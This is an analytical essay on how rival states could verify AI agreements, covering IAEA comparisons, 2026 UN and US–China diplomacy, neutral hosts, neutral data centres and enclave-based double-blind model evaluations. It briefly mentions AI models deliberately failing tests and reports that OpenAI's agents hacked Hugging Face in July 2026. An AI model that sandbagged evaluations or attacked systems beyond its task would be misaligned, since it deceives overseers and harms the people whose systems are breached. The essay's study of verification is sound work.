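Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and Krawec sees more short-term promise for AI in the ones that don't. The strongest candidate is a database of public information. The IAEA's version gathers news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI without government permission.

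Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States sometimes send the IAEA more information than they have to, such as extra trade data. AI companies already publish *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The companies could add the results of safety tests or reports of misuse, but they wouldn't have to.

The inventory has the lowest rating of the tools. Nuclear plant operators list all the material they hold, and data centre operators could likewise list their chips, servers and cooling equipment in a confidential report. Krawec considers the idea sound, but no international body has the power to demand such a list.

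The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easy each tool would be to start, not of how much it would reveal about a determined cheat. A cheat would not announce or voluntarily report a secret training run. The inventory would constrain a cheat more, and two rivals could agree to exchange inventories without first creating an agency. A public database would still help a third-party inspector, which could use it to check tips from one rival's intelligence service against a source that neither rival controlled. Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing its sources of information with one another.

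### Testing the nuclear comparison

The comparison with nuclear inspection depends on several assumptions, including that there is a scarce material inspectors can track. Belfield thinks AI chips fit this role better than uranium does. Each sensitive nuclear good that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips.

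This makes new chips easier to track, but chips resemble the machines that enrich uranium more than the uranium itself. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material is missing from where it was kept. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no loss. Enrichment also leaves particles that a laboratory can find years later, whereas a finished calculation may leave only the operator's own records.

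Nuclear inspectors also work from an agreed figure for how much material is dangerous. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many calculations it takes to train a dangerous AI model. Their proposed ban would begin at 10²⁴ calculations, while the usual threshold for closer government scrutiny in 2024 was 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. The limit would also need to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the calculations needed each year, after five years a training run at the original limit would produce a model that takes 32 times as many calculations today.

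Belfield answers that a threshold only has to show regulators where to look. They can apply it before training starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training or release. This is a good defence of a reporting threshold but a weaker defence of a threshold for a ban, because a ban set at the wrong level either stops harmless work or permits dangerous work.

Leklem and Maheshwari add that weapons inspectors often have a simpler question to answer than AI inspectors would. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and an accused state could dispute that judgement more easily than a laboratory result. Uranium enrichment poses a milder version of this problem. The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but a laboratory can measure how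 enriched the uranium is.

The procedures in the chemical treaty have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's members took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, long enough for AI capabilities to change three to twelve times. A small council like the one in the coalition draft could revise the rules faster, but the states under inspection would have to accept rules that had not yet been written.

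The IAEA's founders could also assume that governments agreed about the danger, because they had seen what atomic bombs did to Japan. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a comparable catastrophe. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave governments a concrete case to discuss, but a computer break-in is much less persuasive than the bombing of Hiroshima.

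Wasil also objects that the IAEA and the OPCW work best on states that the great powers are willing to press. The United States accused Russian forces in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had not officially investigated Russia when Wasil wrote that November. According to Daley, some nuclear agreements between the superpowers rested on rough parity and on each side's knowledge that the other could destroy it, and there may be no similar basis for restraint if one side might win the AI race permanently.

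Wasil still supports international agreements, and replies that they don't have to last forever. An agreement that lasted 10 or 30 years might give researchers enough time to learn how to control very advanced AI. The nuclear record looks better by that standard, since the IAEA's inspections have continued for decades through many disputes.

### Paying the inspectors

Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that a leading AI company could offer a senior engineer 4 to 37 times the salary of an international weapons inspector. Arms control bodies have little experience with this kind of competition because they have usually recruited from fields with few private employers. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, which already drives experienced people away.

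Higher salaries alone could close much of the gap in expertise. Paying 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is less than one large training run can cost. But member states would have to approve salaries far above those of other international officials, and possibly above those of their own ministers. An agency could instead borrow engineers from AI companies, but those engineers might hope to return to the companies they inspected.

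The number of highly paid experts an agency needs also depends on what the agreement requires it to verify. Technicians can count chips and check seals, but deciding whether a model is deliberately failing a test takes experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

### What governments and companies asked for in 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three company heads and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Council at France's invitation.

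Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to asking for inspection. He called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced AI and check one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he did not name a body to do this. Anthropic had already argued that a pause would require each AI company to be able to verify that the others had stopped, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

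OpenAI's proposals have varied. In May it supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its head, Sam Altman, named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These models imply different powers, since the IAEA's inspectors enter nuclear plants while the international aviation body audits national regulators.

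On 22 September OpenAI published a proposal for standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that the next day Altman asked the Council for common ways to test models, assess risks and keep humans in control, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. An inspector needs such standards to measure against, but the standards don't give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

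Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents do and favoured more open-source AI. This openness would let outsiders examine published models but would not help them find secret ones.

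The United States rejected a new global body. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These statements leave little room for a worldwide inspectorate, but they don't rule out the United States and China inspecting each other's systems, which would need no global body.

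China is more open in principle. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, focused instead on defending each country's right to choose its own AI technology and encouraging open-source models. China is also building a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from an inspectorate.

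Britain plans to make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, but Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wants a single set of global standards from it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and called for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same session, French President Emmanuel Macron said that countries should be able to audit the models they use. Such audits would not cover models that a rival keeps to itself. In the press accounts of that week, no government offered to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

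### The US–Chinese dialogue

The two rivals are also discussing smaller steps. They intended the incident channel they agreed on in September for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Such a channel relies on each side to report its own accidents.

The agreement to hold an AI dialogue came out of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes part of the dialogue's difficulty to a gap between expertise and authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing advanced models than any other American body, but it has no power over their release and depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April the White House forced out the center's new director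 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations for a time. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority.

An international inspector needs a competent partner on the host's side, as the IAEA has in each country's national accounting office. The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on the lack of technical institutions supporting the diplomats.

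Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one or two years and to produce several narrow arrangements instead of one treaty. Nuclear and biological misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither country wants AI to help others build nuclear or biological weapons. American government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under Top Secret conditions since April 2024, so at least one side has experts with experience in this testing. If experts from both countries compared their methods, each side could begin to judge the other's tests before either had to admit inspectors.

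## Neutral states as inspectors and hosts

The United States has rejected any new global body for AI, but it and China could still ask a neutral state for help. That state could send its own inspectors or provide the building where an inspection takes place. Inspecting is harder, because an inspector has to understand the evidence and report on it honestly, while a host mostly has to leave the site alone.

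### Four kinds of neutrality

*Legal neutrality* means staying out of other countries' wars and giving neither side military help. A state can also be neutral by having no alliance with either rival, no economic dependence on either, or no frontier AI programme (an effort to build the most capable models). Four possible candidates each have a different mix of these kinds of neutrality.

| | Legally neutral in war | No alliance with either rival | No frontier AI programme | No economic dependence on either rival |
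|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | No, it is an American treaty ally | Yes | No, it relies on American AI and exports more to China than to any other country |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes, although Swiss universities have published an open model | Only partly, since it exports heavily to the United States |
| Singapore | No | Yes, although it hosts American ships and aircraft | Yes | No, it trades heavily with both |
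| United Arab Emirates | No | Doubtful, since the United States keeps forces there | Yes, although it builds smaller models | No, it needs American licences for its AI chips |

Singapore markets itself as a place that all sides can trust. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there, and Chinese companies use it as a first step abroad, as Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*. Neither China nor the United States has let this limit its own power. Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion, but in April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale. In June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model for almost three weeks. Singapore was also the only Southeast Asian country to sign Pax Silica, an American-led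 declaration on AI supply chains, at its launch in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

China would have more reason to doubt a Gulf state that buys American chips, because the United States can withhold future shipments and so has some influence over what runs on the chips already delivered. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

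Still, rivals sometimes accept a mediator that has close ties to one of them. Qatar hosts a large American air base, yet in June it and Pakistan mediated between the United States and Iran, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's news page *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026). But a mediator doesn't normally handle the secrets that an AI inspector would see.

### What protecting powers do

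Switzerland has the longest record of serving both sides of a dispute. It often acts as a *protecting power*, a state that looks after one country's interests in another when the two have broken off relations. During the Second World War it held 219 such mandates for 35 governments, according to Swissinfo. Since 1980 it has represented the United States in Iran, where it handles passports and other consular business and carries messages between the two governments.

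The arrangement has continued through a war. Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran on 11 March because of the fighting, and the ambassador and five Swiss colleagues left by land, but it kept the line of communication open (FDFA, 2026). A small team returned in April after Switzerland consulted both Iran and the United States.

A protecting power needs the consent of both governments. In August 2022 Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine in Moscow and Russia in Kyiv, because Switzerland had joined Western sanctions and in Russia's view was no longer neutral, according to the Cyprus Mail (2022). Switzerland had not joined a military alliance or sent troops, and Russia had accepted it as its representative in Georgia since 2009.

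In September 2026 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a stricter neutrality rule, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). The rule would have banned most cooperation with military alliances, as well as sanctions on countries at war unless the UN imposed them. The foreign minister said that Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

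Switzerland's freedom to join sanctions would matter to China. If Europe imposed sanctions on China during a war over Taiwan, Switzerland might join them, and a Swiss inspectorate could lose China's consent when both sides most needed inspections. The stricter rule would have made Swiss conduct easier to predict, but opponents called it "pro-Russian", so even a promise to treat all countries alike can be seen as taking sides.

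Some Swiss politicians think the drawbacks of the Iranian mandate are too great. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, blames it for Switzerland's softness towards Tehran and its failure to adopt certain EU sanctions, according to Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026). A protecting power also makes few findings of its own and carries messages without certifying that they are true, so its record is better evidence of whether a neutral state can host an inspection than of whether it can judge the results.

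### Two neutrals from each side

Korea offers the closest precedent for neutral inspectors between armed rivals, and the inspections failed within three years. The armistice of July 1953 banned both sides from building up their forces and created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice treated any country whose forces had not fought in Korea as neutral, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet satellites, as Jonsson (2006) explains in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*.

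The commission had 20 inspection teams, and on each team half the officers came from countries chosen by one side and half from countries chosen by the other. Five teams in the North and five in the South watched the ports and railway stations that replacement troops and weapons had to pass through. The other ten were available to investigate suspected violations elsewhere.

In North Korea, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could check only the transports that the authorities had announced. They inspected about four trains a week at one station, and the contents always matched the official figures exactly. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a visit to an airfield where, according to its intelligence, North Korea had hidden smuggled fighter planes in containers. The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When a team finally went, it found no containers,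 and the base commander refused to show the flight records that might have revealed when the planes there had arrived. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the planes dated from the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission reported nothing.

Accounts differ on how freely inspectors could move in the South. Time wrote in 1956 that they had ranged freely there, but Jonsson describes restrictions like the North's from April 1954. In 1955 Sweden recommended abolishing the commission, according to the 1956 newspaper commentary *Arms Inspection In Korea*. In June 1956 the UN Command ordered the teams out of South Korea. It rejected the Communist side's offer to accept a temporary withdrawal in exchange for the right to send periodic teams later, according to the newspaper report *Expulsion in Korea*.

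North Korea's obstruction was not the only reason the United States sought the commission's withdrawal. The U.S. State Department's chapter of documents, *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, also covers the question of bringing advanced weapons into Korea. The UN Command cancelled the armistice's ban on new weapons in 1957. The commission survived with a much smaller role, and its delegates held their 3,000th meeting in 2007 (Stars and Stripes, 2007).

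Each side could trust the two countries it had chosen, but their two votes were enough to block a finding. A report of no violations would have been convincing because the Swedes and Swiss would have had to sign it. A report of a North Korean violation needed Polish and Czechoslovak signatures, so it was very unlikely. A fifth member could have broken the tie but couldn't have made the base commander open the flight records. An AI inspectorate with members chosen by Washington and Beijing would need a way to publish disagreements. Otherwise, the absence of a report could mean either that nothing was wrong or that half the inspectors had refused to sign.

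### The case for a state without AI laboratories

More recently, *AI needs trust*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute in September 2026, warns that an inspecting country with frontier laboratories might go easy on them, or use an inspection to spy on its rivals' methods. Australia has no such laboratories to favour and no frontier programme that stolen secrets would improve.

The author also cites Australia's record on nuclear testing. The 1996 negotiations on the test ban treaty required consensus, which meant a single state could block it, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The author concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the United States, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral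 body.

This concession understates the problem with the alliance, because an inspector without its own AI programme can still pass secrets to an ally that has one. Australia shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, so China would have to assume that anything an Australian inspector learned might reach Washington. Australia also lacks AI companies of its own but is still subject to the influence of American ones. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney describes Australia's access to the most advanced models as dependent on the US government and American companies.

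Whether a country without a frontier programme has less reason to steal depends on what it could steal. Details of a training method are of little use to a state that can't afford to train a leading model. Copied weights could still be useful to it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A state with no leading model would gain more from a stolen copy than a state that already had a similar one. The Lowy argument is therefore stronger for inspectors who see training records than for inspectors who could copy a model.

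### Whether such a state has the skill

A country without frontier laboratories also has few people who know how such laboratories work or how they might hide something. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or roughly US$5 million a year. That would pay for two to ten engineers at the salaries Leklem and Maheshwari estimate for leading AI companies, with nothing left for equipment.

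Britain and Norway studied a similar problem with nuclear weapons. From 2007, their experts worked out how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. No nuclear-armed state and non-nuclear state had attempted this together before. In their main exercise, in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a warhead, and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source replaced the plutonium so that Norway would not learn any weapon secrets.

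*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how the hosts issued the inspectors numbered notepads and read their notes before releasing them. The inspectors put glitter in the adhesive on their seals and photographed the random pattern, which made it hard for the hosts to swap one seal for another. At four points a jointly designed information barrier confirmed that a closed container held the declared material.

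The inspectors were highly confident that the same object had passed through every stage. But none of their measures could confirm that the object had been a real bomb to begin with, a problem the two governments call the *initialization problem*. They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantling, but its role in identifying the warhead was unclear.

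AI inspectors would face a similar division of labour. A neutral state could use seals and digital fingerprints to show that a model under test was the one a company had handed over a month before. Deciding whether the company had handed over its most capable model would take much more knowledge of how such models are built.

In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegian experts acted as inspectors at a British weapons establishment, in an area that Britain did not use for dismantling warheads. According to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and details of the container that would hold the warhead. The Norwegians could not tell how someone might smuggle material out, and they left with an incomplete understanding of the site.

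The two exercises can't show how much of the difference in results came from the inspectors' skill and how much from their access. The inspectors in the more successful exercise, in 2009, came from a nuclear-armed state and may have been more experienced, but they also praised their hosts' "exemplary" cooperation. In the other exercise, the British hosts had instructions to put security first and wait for requests. Britain and Norway are also NATO allies, so neither had much reason to cheat.

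### A data centre on neutral ground

A neutral state could avoid much of the skill problem by hosting the inspection without conducting it. Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral data centre*, run by a third state or an international institution, where both rivals check and monitor the equipment. One rival would submit secret material, such as a model or training records, and the centre's computers would run agreed tests that reveal only the result.

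Either rival would be nervous about a data centre on the other's territory, because the host government could control who and what entered, monitor the signals coming out, and seize the building if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a host that is not strongly aligned with either side, and security that both rivals control. Both would help guard the site through several layers of checks. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both, whether a technician, a replacement chip or a piece of software.

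Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that could hold data, without asking the other. This would protect a state that feared an attack on the site, but it would also let a cheating state erase evidence just before a test exposed it. The agreement would have to specify what happens after a wipe. It could, for example, require the state to submit the same material again at another site, where a fingerprint recorded earlier would show whether the material had changed.

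The veto also should not apply to the verdict. If both rivals had to approve every result before it left the building, a state that failed a test could keep the result from being reported, as happened with the commission in Korea. Harack and colleagues discuss human assessors who could work inside and report one yes-or-no answer at a time, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from a distance. People are harder to control than computers because nobody can wipe their memories. The assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most situations.

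### What the host could do with it

Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting such a centre would give a state much diplomatic or military power, provided that the information inside stays secure. The host would supply land and electricity but could not read the material or choose the tests. It could still threaten to close the centre unless the rivals gave it something. Harack and colleagues suggest several centres in different countries, so that no single host could use this threat.

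If each host has a 5% chance of closing its centre in a given year, and closures are unrelated, the chance that all three centres close in the same year is one in 8,000. But if each centre holds the same secrets and has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is almost 3% a year, compared with 1% for a single centre. Having several centres therefore protects the rivals better against blackmail but raises the risk of theft, unless they use one centre at a time and keep the others empty in reserve.

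Harack and colleagues also consider much larger neutral data centres, where states would train and run their models. Inspectors could then check a model without moving it, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing its chips. The two rivals could move computing power there gradually and in equal steps. If a state with a million advanced chips put 100,000 of them in a neutral country, leaving could mean losing a tenth of its computing power, worth about $3 billion at $30,000 a chip. That might not deter a state that expected a decisive lead.

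A larger share would deter more, but it would also give the host more reason to seize the site. A country that seized 100,000 working chips would have a serious AI programme, so the claim that hosting brings little power fits a small inspection centre better than a large one. The rivals could destroy the chips, but only if their guards acted in time.

### Pressure on the host, and the end of the agreement

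Neutral data centres do not exist yet, but some states already keep sensitive data abroad. In 2017 Estonia agreed to put copies of its land, population and business registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, with protection modelled on an embassy's, according to ComplexDiscovery. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a senior Swiss diplomat, Alexandre Fasel, offered Switzerland as a host for such "digital embassies" and listed neutrality among its advantages, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026).

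Embassy-style protection would make it illegal for the host to enter the site, but it would not physically stop anyone. International law already protected the American embassy in Tehran when students occupied it in 1979 and took its staff hostage. A neutral data centre would need protection from two rivals as well as from its host, whereas Estonia's data embassy is in Luxembourg, its partner in the EU and NATO.

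A host could also face economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods. That November it agreed to cut the tariff to 15% in a deal that included promises of Swiss investment. A host that can't open the machines has no secrets to hand over, but it could still cut the power, refuse visas to one side's engineers, or let a foreign team through the gate. China might also worry about the chips, since American companies design most of the best ones and Washington could stop the supply of replacements.

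War endangers even a host that stays out of it. When the FDFA closed its Tehran embassy in March, it cited the bombing of Iran and Iran's attacks on various countries in the Middle East. A Gulf state with cheap energy and plenty of AI chips might be a convenient host, but a missile strike could stop inspections there even if the rivals wiped every machine in time.

Harack and colleagues say that construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly begin immediately, but that nobody has publicly described a robust way to secure one against the strongest attackers. Having both rivals check the building makes this harder, because each side's experts need close access to equipment that will hold the other's secrets. Disconnecting the centre from outside networks would block many attacks, but the monitoring equipment has to send some information out, or neither government can tell whether someone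 has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues think the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether neutral data centres are developed or found to be infeasible.

The rivals would also have to agree in advance how to close the centre. In an orderly closure, both teams could watch the machines being wiped and then destroy or divide the chips. If the agreement collapsed overnight, each government would have to decide within minutes whether to erase everything, possibly while its engineers were still inside. Encrypting all stored data would help, because destroying the keys is quicker than destroying the disks.

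## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two rival states could guard a neutral data centre together and still disagree about what its machines may reveal. The state relying on an inspection wants to see the evidence behind the verdict, but the inspected state may need to keep that evidence secret. Nuclear inspectors worked on the same problem in the 1990s.

### A red light or a green light

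Under the Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA would have confirmed that surplus plutonium from American and Russian weapons never went back into bombs. Some of it was still in warhead components, whose shape and exact mass were secret. Both powers had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help states without nuclear weapons build them, and many of the agency's inspectors came from those states.

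To measure a component, the host's staff would have put a closed container inside a shielded chamber. One detector would record gamma rays, which show the mixture of plutonium isotopes. Another would count neutrons, which indicate the mass once the mixture is known. A computer inside the chamber would then compare the readings with agreed limits to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and whether its mass was above the minimum. Outside the chamber, inspectors would see only a red or green light for each question.

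The host had to be sure that this information barrier did not leak secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter that broadcast the readings or lights that flickered in a pattern encoding the mass. A hidden switch could also turn the lights green whatever the container held, so the inspectors had to be sure that the result was real. Whichever side built the device could plant such a trick. Once the device had measured a secret component, the host could not safely let inspectors take the device away to examine it.

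Random selection would reduce the second worry. Suppose the host builds ten devices, and the inspectors pick one to use and five others to take apart before any of them has measured a secret. If the host rigs one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors use it. Rigging more devices gives the host worse odds, because the inspectors will probably take apart a rigged one. But the inspectors have to be able to recognise a rigged device. That is plausible for a radiation detector made of simple parts, but much less so for an Nvidia H100 AI chip, which has 80 billion transistors.

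A green light also proves only that the object has the properties tested. Any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would have passed, whether or not it came from a warhead.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such arrangements. *Structured transparency* means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then enforcing those rules. A simple example is an airport sniffer dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

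Suppose two rival states have agreed not to release any model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent. One state submits its model, the other state's chemists write 500 secret questions, and a sealed machine puts the questions to the model and reports "pass" or "fail".

| Part | What it requires | In this inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The machine uses the weights and the questions, but neither government can read the other's material, and nor can the machine's operators |
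| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the information behind it | The relying state learns "pass" but cannot reconstruct the weights or the model's answers |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where the information came from | A digital fingerprint shows that these are the weights of the released model, and a signature shows that the questions came from the agreed chemists |
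| Output verification | Recipients can check how the information was processed | Both governments can confirm that the machine asked all 500 questions and applied the agreed pass mark |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the agreed authority | Replacing the questions, repeating the test or opening the machine takes the consent of both governments |

The plutonium device did well on the first two parts, since the chamber hid the readings and the lights revealed little. Verification was harder. Trask and colleagues expect hiding information to make verification harder in general, because recipients often need some of the hidden information before they can trust the rest. For example, a driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her address, but a date of birth cut out of the card would not be convincing proof.

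The usual solution is a trusted third party who sees everything and passes on only the relevant fact. Someone then has to watch the third party, which Trask and colleagues call the *recursive oversight problem*. Any human inspectorate for AI would have this problem. A sealed machine is attractive because no person would have to see both sides' secrets.

The framework does not specify what each side should be allowed to learn. Governments would still have to negotiate that, as they once negotiated the number of nuclear inspections.

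### A computer its owner cannot read

The sealed machine in the example would rely on *confidential computing*, which runs code in a protected part of a chip, called an *enclave*, that the machine's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

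Before anyone sends in a secret, the chip signs a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave, a step called *attestation*. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the software. Changing even one comma in the program produces a completely different string.

Two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave to answer a question together. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes two numbers, announces which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave's fingerprint matches the program, then sends in their balance.

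Publishing a file's fingerprint also prevents a state from later passing off a different file as the original. A fingerprint used this way is called a *cryptographic commitment*. It reveals almost nothing about the file, although a careful state would add random characters before computing the fingerprint so that nobody could identify a short file by guessing its contents.

### From computation to verdict

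Harack and colleagues combine these tools in a scheme that they call *verifiable confidential computing*. It would work in six steps.

1. The rivals check and monitor two data centres, one belonging to the inspected state and one on neutral ground. They make sure that no data can enter or leave either one unnoticed.
2. The inspected state trains or runs its models in its own centre. Equipment there fingerprints the data that pass between groups of chips and sends the relying state only the fingerprints.
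3. When a check is due, the inspected state sends the original data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. A sealed machine decrypts them and calculates the fingerprints again. If the state has altered anything, the new fingerprints will not match the old ones.
4. The relying state loads its tests into the same machine. Both governments have read the program that runs the tests, but the inspected state has not seen the questions.
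5. The machine runs the tests and gives both governments the verdict.
6. The machine deletes the data, and both governments confirm the deletion.

Harack and colleagues know of no system that achieves all this, but think existing hardware could come close. Only the neutral centre strictly needs sealed chips, so the scheme could cover older chips elsewhere. The tests would also examine the data themselves, which provide far more information about compliance than indirect signs such as power use.

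In a stricter version, equipment at the edge of the data centre would encrypt every outgoing file with two keys, one from each government. The inspected state could not use a newly trained model elsewhere until the relying state had finished its checks and released its key. A state that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have good reason to answer questions quickly. But the relying state could also withhold its key on a pretext, so the inspected state would probably accept this only if it had the same power over the other's models.

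The scheme can check only rules that governments can turn into digital tests. It also has trouble with AI that uses outside tools. If a model browses the internet as it works, it can send and receive data that the fingerprints inside the data centre do not account for. This is a large gap because many AI agents now work this way.

### Hiding where the chips are

Armed forces might let a rival check what their chips are doing but not learn where the chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility and seal it, and the owner would then drive it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it.

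The sensors might reveal a container's location. A rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and note exactly when each container's readings jumped. A few such signals from different places would be enough to find a container. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

Ordinary monitoring equipment can also leak secrets. Measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a sealed computation, while totals over longer periods are much safer. Inspectors who proposed using power meters to check a training cap would therefore have to agree on how coarse the readings should be.

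### Trials with companies

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a sealed test with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. In a real test, Anthropic would have hidden its model and the institute would have hidden its questions. The trial used public stand-ins, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows from CAMEL-bio (a set of biology questions). Each side also supplied a fake version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. After both sides approved the code, the enclave ran it, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

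*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports an evaluation that took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent most of the time reaching agreement, so a test that two hostile governments had to approve might take far longer.

The trial protected no real secrets, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture (the way its parts fit together). The model was also small enough to run on one chip. Larger models run on many chips, and the timing of messages between those chips might leak information.

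In August 2026, Google announced a later trial that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

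Code was a harder problem than weights or questions. Each side wants to read any program that will handle its secrets, but a company's program for running its model is also secret. Trask, Messing and their co-authors let the company black out parts of its program. Separate software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

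In the Google trial, this check could not cover everything because Gemini depended on some of Google's own functions, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. A rival government could hardly accept this arrangement, because the company under test controlled much of the evidence that the test was fair.

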